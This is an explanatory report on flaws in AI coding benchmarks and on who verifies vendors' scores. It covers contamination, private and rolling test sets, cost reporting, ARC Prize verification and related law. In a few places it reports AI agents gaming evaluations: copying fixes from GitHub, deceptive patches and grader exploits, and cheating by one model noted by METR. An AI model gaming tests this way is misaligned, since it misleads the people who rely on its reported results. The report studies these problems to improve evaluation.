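### OpenAI's two retirements

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and its scores became a standard part of launch announcements. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, advised other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew its recommendation of Pro after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. It named no replacement, but said it hoped experienced programmers would write new benchmarks specifically to test models.

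Pro approached saturation much faster than Verified. The leading models' pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about 7 points a month. On Verified, OpenAI's launch score was 33.2% and the best score eighteen months later was 80.9%, a rise of less than 3 points a month. Some of the difference is probably real progress in the models, and some comes from agents that copied fixes from GitHub.

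Both benchmarks took their tasks from old pull requests, and OpenAI now attributes many of their faults to this. Programmers wrote the original issues and tests for colleagues they could talk to, often over a long discussion, so they had no reason to put every requirement in the issue or to write tests that would accept a different solution. Replacing one of these benchmarks with a harder one also built from pull requests doesn't fix this problem.

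Other companies did not follow OpenAI's February decision. In June, Anthropic still reported 95.5% on Verified for Claude Mythos 5, and LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. But companies began to attach warnings. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to a footnote about memorisation checks in Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, after recommending Pro for two months, it put an asterisk on the model's Pro score because labs had "noted evidence of memorization".

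By September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were launching new models with scores on DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tasks from scratch. Companies also report scores on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but it gave no scores for competitors and did not describe what the benchmark contains. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor on an internal coding test, and Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on CursorBench. Ganhotra notes that nobody outside these companies can check the figures.

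### Who decides when a test has expired

OpenAI's July announcement drew accusations of bad faith. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a repost of a Chinese technology article, points out that xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI. Its headline quotes a reader's jibe that sore losers change the exam.

The evidence against Pro doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Datacurve had published its own critical audit in May, and Scale AI later repaired or discarded most of the tasks. OpenAI must have begun its audit before the final weeks, because an audit with five engineers per task takes a while. The timing of the announcement is harder to defend, because OpenAI was competing on the benchmark and could choose when to publish.

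Still, OpenAI could damage Verified's reputation, but it could not stop Anthropic or DeepSeek from reporting scores on it. A company has far more control over a benchmark it owns, and it doesn't always use that control to make its own products look better. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, replaced its benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 with a harder version in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, so its gap behind Opus grew from about 5 points to about 22. Perhaps SWE-2 had been tuned for tasks like those in the old version.

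### Tasks newer than the model

Maintainers can avoid retiring a benchmark by continually replacing its tasks with new ones that models have had no chance to train on. LiveCodeBench does this for programming-contest problems, and SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, does it for bug fixes.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. The team downloaded about 450,000 pull requests and kept the roughly 153,400 that resolved an issue, changed the tests and met a few other conditions. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Software ran the tests before and after each human fix, as the SWE-bench team had done. This produced 21,336 tasks, 294 of which made up the first version of the benchmark.

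No person reviews tasks at this scale. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review and had it predict whether an issue was clear and its tests fair. On 413 examples set aside for checking, the model was right about clarity 79% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 80% of the time, because 329 of the examples had that label. The model was right about the fairness of the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the same kind of guess. The team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone. Models used in more recent audits seem to be much better at these judgments.

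Each task includes the dates of its issue and pull request, and the leaderboard marks a result as potentially contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. Every model runs five times in the same simple harness.

In 2025 the team compared models' scores on Verified with their scores on tasks from March and April of that year. DeepSeek-V3's March version lost almost half its score, falling from 39.7% to 21.3%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination had inflated some models' Verified scores. Unreviewed tasks would lower every model's score somewhat. The difference between the two drops suggests contamination, but harder tasks could also affect the two models differently.

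Fresh tasks arrive slowly, which makes the results noisy. By April 2026 SWE-rebench was ranking models on 57 problems from February. First and tenth place were 5.3 points apart, which is equivalent to three problems. For the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, the leaderboard gave a standard error of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between runs on the same 57 problems. The luck of which problems came up that month adds about

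$$\sqrt{\frac{0.653 \times 0.347}{57}} \approx 6.3$$

points. This matters less for comparing two models on the same problems than for interpreting either score on its own.

Scores from different months are hard to compare. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% on January's problems and 57.4% on February's, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% to 58.5% and overtook it. The problems were different, and the team had also removed an 80-step limit and begun giving agents the names of functions that the tests call, which prevents failures like the one over `get_annotation`. The leaderboard also drops older models such as o3. A rolling benchmark is therefore good for comparing models in the same month, but it doesn't show well how much models have improved in a year.

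It also can't guarantee an uncontaminated score on the day a model comes out, when people most want one, because no task is newer than the model yet. GPT-5.4's version is dated 5 March, so every February problem was older than the model. The risk of contamination is small in that case because training data usually ends months before a release.

Fresh tasks don't stop agents from looking up the answer, because a programmer has already published each fix on GitHub. The SWE-rebench team turned off web search in Claude Code and Codex. Another coding agent, Junie, had no option to turn it off, so the team checked by hand that its runs had not relied on searches beyond the task's own GitHub repository. This check did not rule out lookups, because the fix is in that repository.

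The tasks don't stay fresh either. By June the team had published 860 of them, sorted by month, on a site run by Harbor, which lets anyone audit them but also lets any developer train on them.

### Tasks that outsiders cannot see

Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination for longer, but this helps only if companies report scores on the secret tasks. Scale AI took SWE-Bench Pro's tasks from both public and private code, but OpenAI reported scores on the public part and recommended that others do the same.

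Some newer benchmarks keep most or all of their tasks private. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, including billing and tax systems, so the solutions have never been online. The top entry, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, passed 38.8% of its attempts. But private code is hard to get, and the benchmark has only ten tasks. Its 640 runs are eight attempts at each task by each of eight agents, and the repeated attempts don't measure how well an agent would do on other tasks.

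Working engineers wrote the 100 change requests in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), which cover 87 open-source projects. As a compromise, Pigott released 24 of them with their graders and results, and held back the other 76. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to the untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify lazy and deliberately deceptive patches correctly, which tests for weaknesses like those BenchJack exploited.

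Outsiders can use the 24 public tasks as a sample to judge the hidden ones, but only roughly. Suppose Pigott chose them at random and a careful audit found no flaws in them. If 11 of the 100 tasks were flawed, there would still be about a 4% chance of that result, so the audit could not comfortably rule out ten flawed tasks among the hidden 76.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, departs further from the SWE-bench model. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole instead of running tests on it. A solution therefore can't fail because a hidden test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, and an agent has no grading script to tamper with. OpenAI concedes that this approach takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary. The approach also makes scores expensive to reproduce. To check OpenAI's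 figure of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, an outsider would need the same tasks and a comparable group of reviewers, whose standards might still differ from those of the original group.

Keeping a benchmark secret always makes its errors harder for outsiders to find. Researchers found the faults in Verified and Pro because they could read the tasks, and found HAL's grading errors because it had published its files. If Expert-SWE (Internal) has a test as bad as pylint's, only OpenAI could notice. Secret tasks are therefore better held by an outside evaluator than by the company whose model is being tested, because the outsider has less to gain from leaving an error uncorrected. Even an outside evaluator can keep only the solutions and graders entirely secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the task text to its developer's servers.

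### What a solved task costs

New tasks do not stop developers from raising their scores by spending more on computing, as Princeton University researchers argued in the 2024 paper *AI Agents That Matter*. As bdtechtalks summarises it in *Why AI agent benchmarks are flawed*, a developer can have a model produce hundreds or thousands of answers, then choose one by a check such as a majority vote or running the code. This raises both accuracy and cost, but most benchmarks of the time reported only accuracy. The researchers also objected that agent benchmarks were small and rarely kept a hidden set of tasks, which made it easy to tune an agent to the test. They recommended that developers optimise accuracy and cost together.

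An invented example shows how much the bill can change a comparison. Agent A passes 80% of tasks at $4.00 per task, and agent B passes 78% at $0.50. Failed attempts cost money too, so the cost of each solved task is

$$\frac{\$4.00}{0.80} = \$5.00 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{\$0.50}{0.78} \approx \$0.64 \quad \text{for B}.$$

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks A first, though B solves almost as many tasks for about an eighth of the cost. Over 100 tasks, A solves two more than B and costs $350 more.

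Whether that is worth it depends on costs the benchmark leaves out. If an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, A costs $30.00 per solved task and B about $26.28, which makes the choice between them much closer.

A second invented example concerns retries. An agent solves 60% of tasks per attempt, its attempts are independent, and it may try three times with a perfect checker that recognises a correct answer. It then solves

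$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^3 = 93.6\%$$

of the tasks with no improvement in the model. If it stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer, it makes $1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56$ attempts per task on average. Dividing 1.56 by 0.936 gives 1.67 attempts per solved task, exactly the same as for a single try at 60%. So cost per solved task would not reveal the retries at all, whereas cost per task would be 56% higher. A leaderboard needs to show both accuracy and cost per task.

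Real attempts are far from independent. On SWE-rebench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.3% of problems per attempt. If attempts were independent, it would pass 99.5% at least once in five tries, but it passed only 70.2% because it tends to fail the same problems each time. Retries therefore help less on such tasks than the textbook calculation suggests, and a real checker would also make mistakes.

SWE-rebench now lists the cost of each problem beside the pass rate. The last column of this table divides one by the other.

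| Agent | Pass rate | Cost per problem | Cost per passed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.3% | $1.12 | $1.72 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 64.4% | $0.62 | $0.96 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 59.6% | $0.14 | $0.23 |
| Claude Code, mainly using Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | $4.91 | $8.41 |

The first three ran in SWE-rebench's own harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness, cost more than four times as much as SWE-rebench's harness with the same main model and solved fewer problems. The test is not quite fair to Claude Code, which is designed for use with a programmer present and sometimes stops to ask a question that nobody is there to answer in an automated run.

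Costs, like scores, depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5.29 per problem in SWE-rebench's August 2025 results and $0.91 in September, mainly because the team had turned on caching, which makes it cheaper to resend text the model has already processed.

### Accuracy and cost on HAL

Another Princeton-led group, including some of the same researchers, built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to report accuracy alongside cost. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Before HAL, only two of those benchmarks had results for at least four of the models in the same harness.

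An agent needs only a small standard function that takes a task and returns an answer to work with HAL. HAL spreads the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. It also records every model call and its price. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Readers can enter new prices on a leaderboard page such as Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* to recalculate the costs.

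HAL plots each agent by accuracy and cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. An agent off the frontier is a poor choice at any budget, at least on that benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per solved task. o3 had the top score on that benchmark and, according to Princeton University, also cost less than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

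Higher reasoning effort settings, which cost more, lowered accuracy in most of HAL's comparisons, although they raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on GAIA.

Princeton University's *HAL* team says on its page that it has paused adding new models, so its results don't cover those that companies launched in autumn 2026. The team also says that CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, is solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it with a harness based on Claude Code than with the one HAL had been using, and the team also corrected a few grading errors by hand. HAL's earlier score had evidently understated what Opus could do, which is a risk of running every model in a harness chosen by the evaluator. The team has since added a dashboard on agents' reliability, including how consistently they perform.

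Other leaderboards also report cost. Cognition plots FrontierCode scores against the average cost of a run at list prices, and Epoch AI includes the average cost of each DeepSWE entry in its downloadable data.

Reporting cost alongside scores shows which agents rely on expensive harnesses or heavy retrying, but it can also make cheating look good. An agent that copies an answer usually takes fewer steps than one that works it out, so it would look both accurate and cheap.

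### Leaderboards with an audit trail

The repairs so far change the tasks or add a column to the results. In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed changing what leaderboards must publish, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an essay that *Communications of the ACM* has accepted. The trail would include how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for that part. Companies would have to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks.

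Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that the benchmark's sponsor has disowned it. OpenAI's audits would not have helped the director much because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks were broken.

The missing labels make a large difference. A score of 80.3% on Pro means about 587 passes out of 731. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, and the agent's score on the sound ones could be anything from

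$$\frac{587 - 249}{482} \approx 70\%$$

to 100%, depending on how many of its passes were on broken tasks. With a label for each task, anyone with the agent's results could calculate the exact figure. Anthropic's filters for memorised tasks work in a similar way.

A second score can also reorder a leaderboard. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks flagged in their audit of tasks and transcripts, scores rose by 10.5 percent on average and rankings shifted. Removing impossible tasks raises a score, but removing leaked ones should lower it.

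*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) demonstrates one way to check for leakage. For each of 20 tasks from a small version of Verified, the auditors fixed two web searches in advance, one for the task's ID and one for a distinctive ten-token phrase from its description. They ran the 40 searches on 25 August and checked the first ten results of each for the task and its solution. They treated a hit only as a lead until a person had examined the original page, and recorded the answer as unknown where evidence was missing. This check costs little and is easy to repeat, but a hit does not prove memorisation.

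Audits can have errors too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined a method that tests a benchmark by altering its tasks, and found five ways the software could fail without warning. The researchers had introduced one of these faults while repairing the audit. They ask anyone who offers audit results as evidence for governance to publish a history of the errors found and fixed. That seems a reasonable addition to Ganhotra's list, especially now that models do so much of the auditing.

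One item on the list could do harm. If the maintainers of Verified publish a note that a pylint test requires a function called `get_annotation`, future models may learn the name from the note. For a live benchmark, it is safer to put the requirement in the instructions, as Scale AI did when it repaired Pro, or to drop the task.

The proposal also covers the benchmark more thoroughly than it covers the test run. A company could publish a complete audit of the tasks and still run its model in a harness that leaks answers, or report the best of five attempts. Catching either problem requires the transcripts or a rerun by someone else.

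## Who checks vendors' scores now, and why nobody has to

Several organisations outside the AI companies check some scores by rerunning tests and reading transcripts. But none of them is responsible for confirming the figures in a launch announcement, and a company can publish a score without asking any of them.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when it launched the model in September. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That matched the score of the model Astra replaced and was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. So buyers had an outside assessment, and OpenAI included the index in its own comparison table. But Artificial Analysis chooses its own tests and settings, so its index doesn't confirm or refute most of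 the other scores in that table.

The table compares the main evaluators. ARC Prize is the nonprofit foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Models and access | Who pays | Can a company refuse or ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Coding, cybersecurity and other capabilities that matter for security | US companies' models by agreement, and Chinese models with public weights | US government | It can refuse early access and need not act on results |
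| AISI | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Leading models, some before release, by agreement | UK government | Same as CAISI |
| METR | How long a task agents can complete, and whether developers could lose control of them | Leading models, some before release, by agreement | Donors and a small EU contract; companies supply free model use | Same as CAISI |
| Epoch AI | Public benchmarks and its own | Mostly released models | Grants and commissioned work, some of it for OpenAI | It can't easily refuse once a model is on sale, but can ignore results |
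| Artificial Analysis | An index of about ten tests, plus price and speed | Most major models, some before release | Subscriptions and private testing, with AI companies among the customers | Same as Epoch AI |
| ARC Prize | Its own puzzles, on hidden tasks | Models it selects, if the provider agrees not to keep the tasks | Donors, including AI companies | It can refuse the data terms, but a sponsor can't delay publication |
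| Academic leaderboards such as HAL | Public benchmarks in a common harness | Released models, while money and staff last | Universities and research grants | Same as Epoch AI |

The government institutes and METR get the most access to new models, but they mostly test for danger. Evaluators that test ordinary coding and office work usually have no more access than a paying customer.

Companies also rarely respond in public to what outsiders find. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and three colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific public response, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. The true share of ignored findings is probably lower, because a company may fix a problem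 without crediting the finder. The study covers only safety findings, and a company has less reason to respond to a disputed coding score than to a dangerous flaw.

### How a company's policies can block a test

A company can make a model hard to test even after releasing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's filters screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any flagged prompt. Evaluators who used the developer interface got a refusal instead, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

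The evaluators therefore had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis let Opus 4.8 answer about 8% of the tasks in its index and published the combined score. Vals AI, a testing company, published scores both with and without Opus 4.8's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with those answers included and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, a drop from second place to 94th. Claude Code recorded the switch between models in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a tester who missed the log could have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

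Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the hidden tasks for that long. In September the programmer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3, the newest set of puzzles.

Anthropic's filters were there to prevent misuse, and a score that includes refusals reflects what customers will get. Nothing suggests that Anthropic designed these policies to avoid scrutiny. But because of them, the strongest available outside check did not happen, and nobody could require Anthropic to make an exception.

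### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize Verified is the closest thing to certification for a benchmark score. When the ARC Prize foundation announced the programme in November 2025, it said companies had been publishing ARC-AGI scores based on different tasks and prompts, some of them to promote a product or raise money. The foundation now recognises a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks.

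The foundation first chooses a model to test. To qualify, a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers needs its model to be good at more than these puzzles. The foundation then writes a settings file that names the model, its effort level and its token limits, and runs the test with public software. By default, it gives models no web search or other tools. For the first two generations of puzzles, it publishes the outputs, costs and score on each task. For ARC-AGI-3, it posts replays of the model's moves.

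The foundation holds two sets of hidden tasks, one semi-private and one private. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which means sending the tasks to the provider's servers. Providers must agree not to retain the tasks, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that they could still leak. The foundation uses the private set, which almost nobody can see, for a competition. To watch for leaks, it compares models' scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more chance to train on the public tasks, so if the gap in scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

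Smaller developers can ask for verification if their system is fully open source. The foundation inspects the code, swaps in the hidden tasks and runs the system for up to 12 hours. It accepts the new score only if it is within 3 percentage points of the public one for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A developer with a verified score may display a badge beside it. If someone manipulates a result, the foundation can remove it, announce the removal and ban the developer from future tests.

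An outside panel oversees the process. Its current members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They review the testing policy and methods, but ARC Prize says they do not review every result.

Five AI labs donated money to help build ARC-AGI-3 when the programme began. The foundation discloses its donors and says they can't see hidden tasks early or influence what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. The foundation publishes an unreleased model's results within 30 days of the model's release, so a sponsor can't suppress a bad result. These are better protections than most evaluators have published. Companies in many industries pay for their own certification, so the donations don't disqualify the programme, though coming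 to depend on them would weaken its position.

The main limit is that verification covers only ARC-AGI puzzles, and no equivalent programme exists for SWE-bench Pro or OSWorld.

### Two verified scores for one model

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the foundation's harness made its models look worse than they were. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn, with only a record of recent moves and short notes. OpenAI ran the public games with reasoning retained and old messages summarised, as they are in ChatGPT. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

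When Astra came out about five weeks later, the foundation tested it both ways. The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
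| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the one with OpenAI's features is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each score with the harness that produced it.

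OpenAI's announcement led with Astra's 99.9%. News reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. Both of Astra's scores had been verified, but OpenAI could choose which to advertise, and as the 99.9% spread, coverage left out that it came from a different harness.

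The results also show gaps in the foundation's rules. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all twelve of its Astra runs cost more than $17,000. It also bases each score on a single run. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and one run at each setting can't show whether that was chance.

### OpenAI, Epoch AI and FrontierMath

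FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it, when no earlier model had passed 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about either.

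Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded that Epoch should have been more open. He said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also kept a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. When the public version of o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch scored it at about 10%, though Epoch used a newer set of problems and OpenAI may have used more computing power.

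None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the answers. But outsiders could not rule it out from the headline score, and Epoch, the evaluator, had agreed not to disclose a fact that readers needed to judge that score. After the dispute, Epoch began disclosing OpenAI's role and what OpenAI can see. Such problems are expensive to write, and few organisations apart from AI companies would have paid for them.

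METR has a stricter policy. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. But it relies on significant free model access from those companies for its tests and its own research and engineering, and losing that access would hurt. AISI also supports METR, so two of the evaluators in the table are connected.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access may matter more than money. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator could therefore soften its conclusions or avoid asking for more time. There is no direct evidence that either has happened, though it would be hard to detect, and METR did publish unflattering findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. *This is how evaluators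 test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions about the field's independence remain.

### What safety laws require

The laws written for the most powerful AI models mostly concern catastrophes. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

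SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An inflated score for fixing bugs would not normally violate this ban, but it might if the company used the score as evidence about danger, as Anthropic did when it argued that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than a model it had already judged safe. In that situation, though, the concern is a score that is too low. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian law.

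The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and keep records of the results for the EU's AI Office, which can also test the models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to using independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. But signing is voluntary, and these evaluations are meant to find large-scale risks to the public. The Act does not require anyone to check the pass rates vendors advertise.

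Legislators had good reasons for these priorities. A model that helps someone build a weapon can harm people who never bought the model, while an exaggerated coding score mainly harms customers and investors, whom ordinary commercial law is supposed to protect.

### Would a false score break advertising law?

In principle, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against deceptive claims about AI benchmark scores, since nothing exempts them from its rules on advertising. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites a test, the company must have evidence of that kind.

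The FTC has already applied these rules to accuracy claims for AI products. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, close to chance. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. In an earlier case, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without support that its face-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market.

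Computer and phone buyers have also sued over benchmarks. In 2014 Intel settled a class action alleging that it had manipulated test scores for its Pentium 4 processor. Samsung later settled another over phones designed to run faster when they detected a benchmark app, which is close to reward hacking. But no well-known case concerns a general-purpose AI model's benchmark score.

One likely reason is that most disputed scores are true in a narrow sense. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI disclosed in footnotes that it had used its own settings. To win, the FTC would have to show that the overall impression misled customers about something that mattered to them. A claim to be the "most intelligent" model is so vague that a court might treat it as ordinary boasting. A score that a company invented, or got with a harness it knew contained the answers, would be much easier to challenge.

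Competitors can also sue over false advertising, and they have the expertise to spot a bad score. But they publish similar tables, and a lawsuit would let the defendant examine how they produced their own numbers. Advertising law discourages companies from lying outright, but it doesn't create a validator, because it works after the fact and only if someone complains.

### No agreed way to run a test

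A regulator that wanted to check a score would have to decide what counts as a valid test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, notes that no technical standards exist for evaluating the most advanced models' capabilities. As a result, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The guide treats outside assessment as something developers may find useful, and it does not cover general performance tests.

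There is no standard even for basic matters. CAISI found that evaluators disagreed about whether agents on SWE-bench Verified could use the internet, so Hamin and Edelman recommend defining what an agent may do on each benchmark. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was about how much of its own reasoning a model could remember. There is also no rule about what a company must disclose. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card doesn't even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of how often Astra makes things up.

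Without a standard, two organisations can get very different scores and both be right. An official validator would first have to choose between them, and that choice could determine which company ranks higher.

### Costs, deadlines and tests that wear out

The foundation's twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 at list prices, for one model on one benchmark, which is about nine times what HAL spent on its whole study. Costs have risen partly because tasks are longer and new models are expensive. Creating the tasks can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

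AI companies could easily afford these sums, but then the evaluator would be taking money from the companies whose scores it checks. Governments could pay instead, though so far they have mostly funded safety tests.

Testers are also short of time. Some told Axios that they now get days with an unreleased model instead of weeks. Several testers may also share one connection with a usage limit, which rules out large tests. Outsiders can test for as long as they like after the release, but by then the public will already have seen the launch scores.

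The scores may not be final on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found changes after publication. According to TNW's account of that report, five metrics changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Most of the changes favoured Astra, but two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up.

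OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because those details are still changing. That makes bad faith less likely, but it also means an outsider with early access might have checked a number the company then replaced.

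Benchmarks also become obsolete quickly. The foundation announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra nearly solved it in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in early December that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider's harness. A standards body that took two years to approve a test would finish long after the test had stopped distinguishing between models.

Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. Soon after Astra's launch, it released a version with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it says exist to prevent gaming. Comparisons in its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) suggest that the original Astra had dropped from 61 points to about 57 by November, though the model had presumably not got worse. Frequent revision keeps an index useful for comparing current models, but it would make certification awkward because a certificate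 from September would mean something different by November.

### The companies' side

AI companies can fairly argue that they know best how to run their own models. OpenAI was largely right about the harness in its complaint about ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation now reports both kinds of score. OpenAI says this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low outside score to a harness that discarded reasoning. An official score from a poor setup would also mislead buyers, and it would carry more authority than a company's own figure.

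The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave scores unchecked. OpenAI found the fault because the foundation had published its software and game logs, and the foundation could then test the proposed settings itself. If a company knows how to run its model well, that is a reason to share its settings so outsiders can try them.

Companies also publish evidence against themselves. OpenAI's audits undermined two benchmarks on which its models scored well. Anthropic corrected its own BrowseComp results. OpenAI has worked with outside testers since GPT-4, and some of them review its methods as well as its models. But this outside testing covers areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI decides which areas to include and when to publish an audit of a benchmark.

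Outsiders make mistakes too. HAL made grading errors, and CAISI gave its agents incomplete instructions. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gave Astra's standard score as 66% in a post, but anyone could catch the error by checking the foundation's own table, which listed 62.7%.

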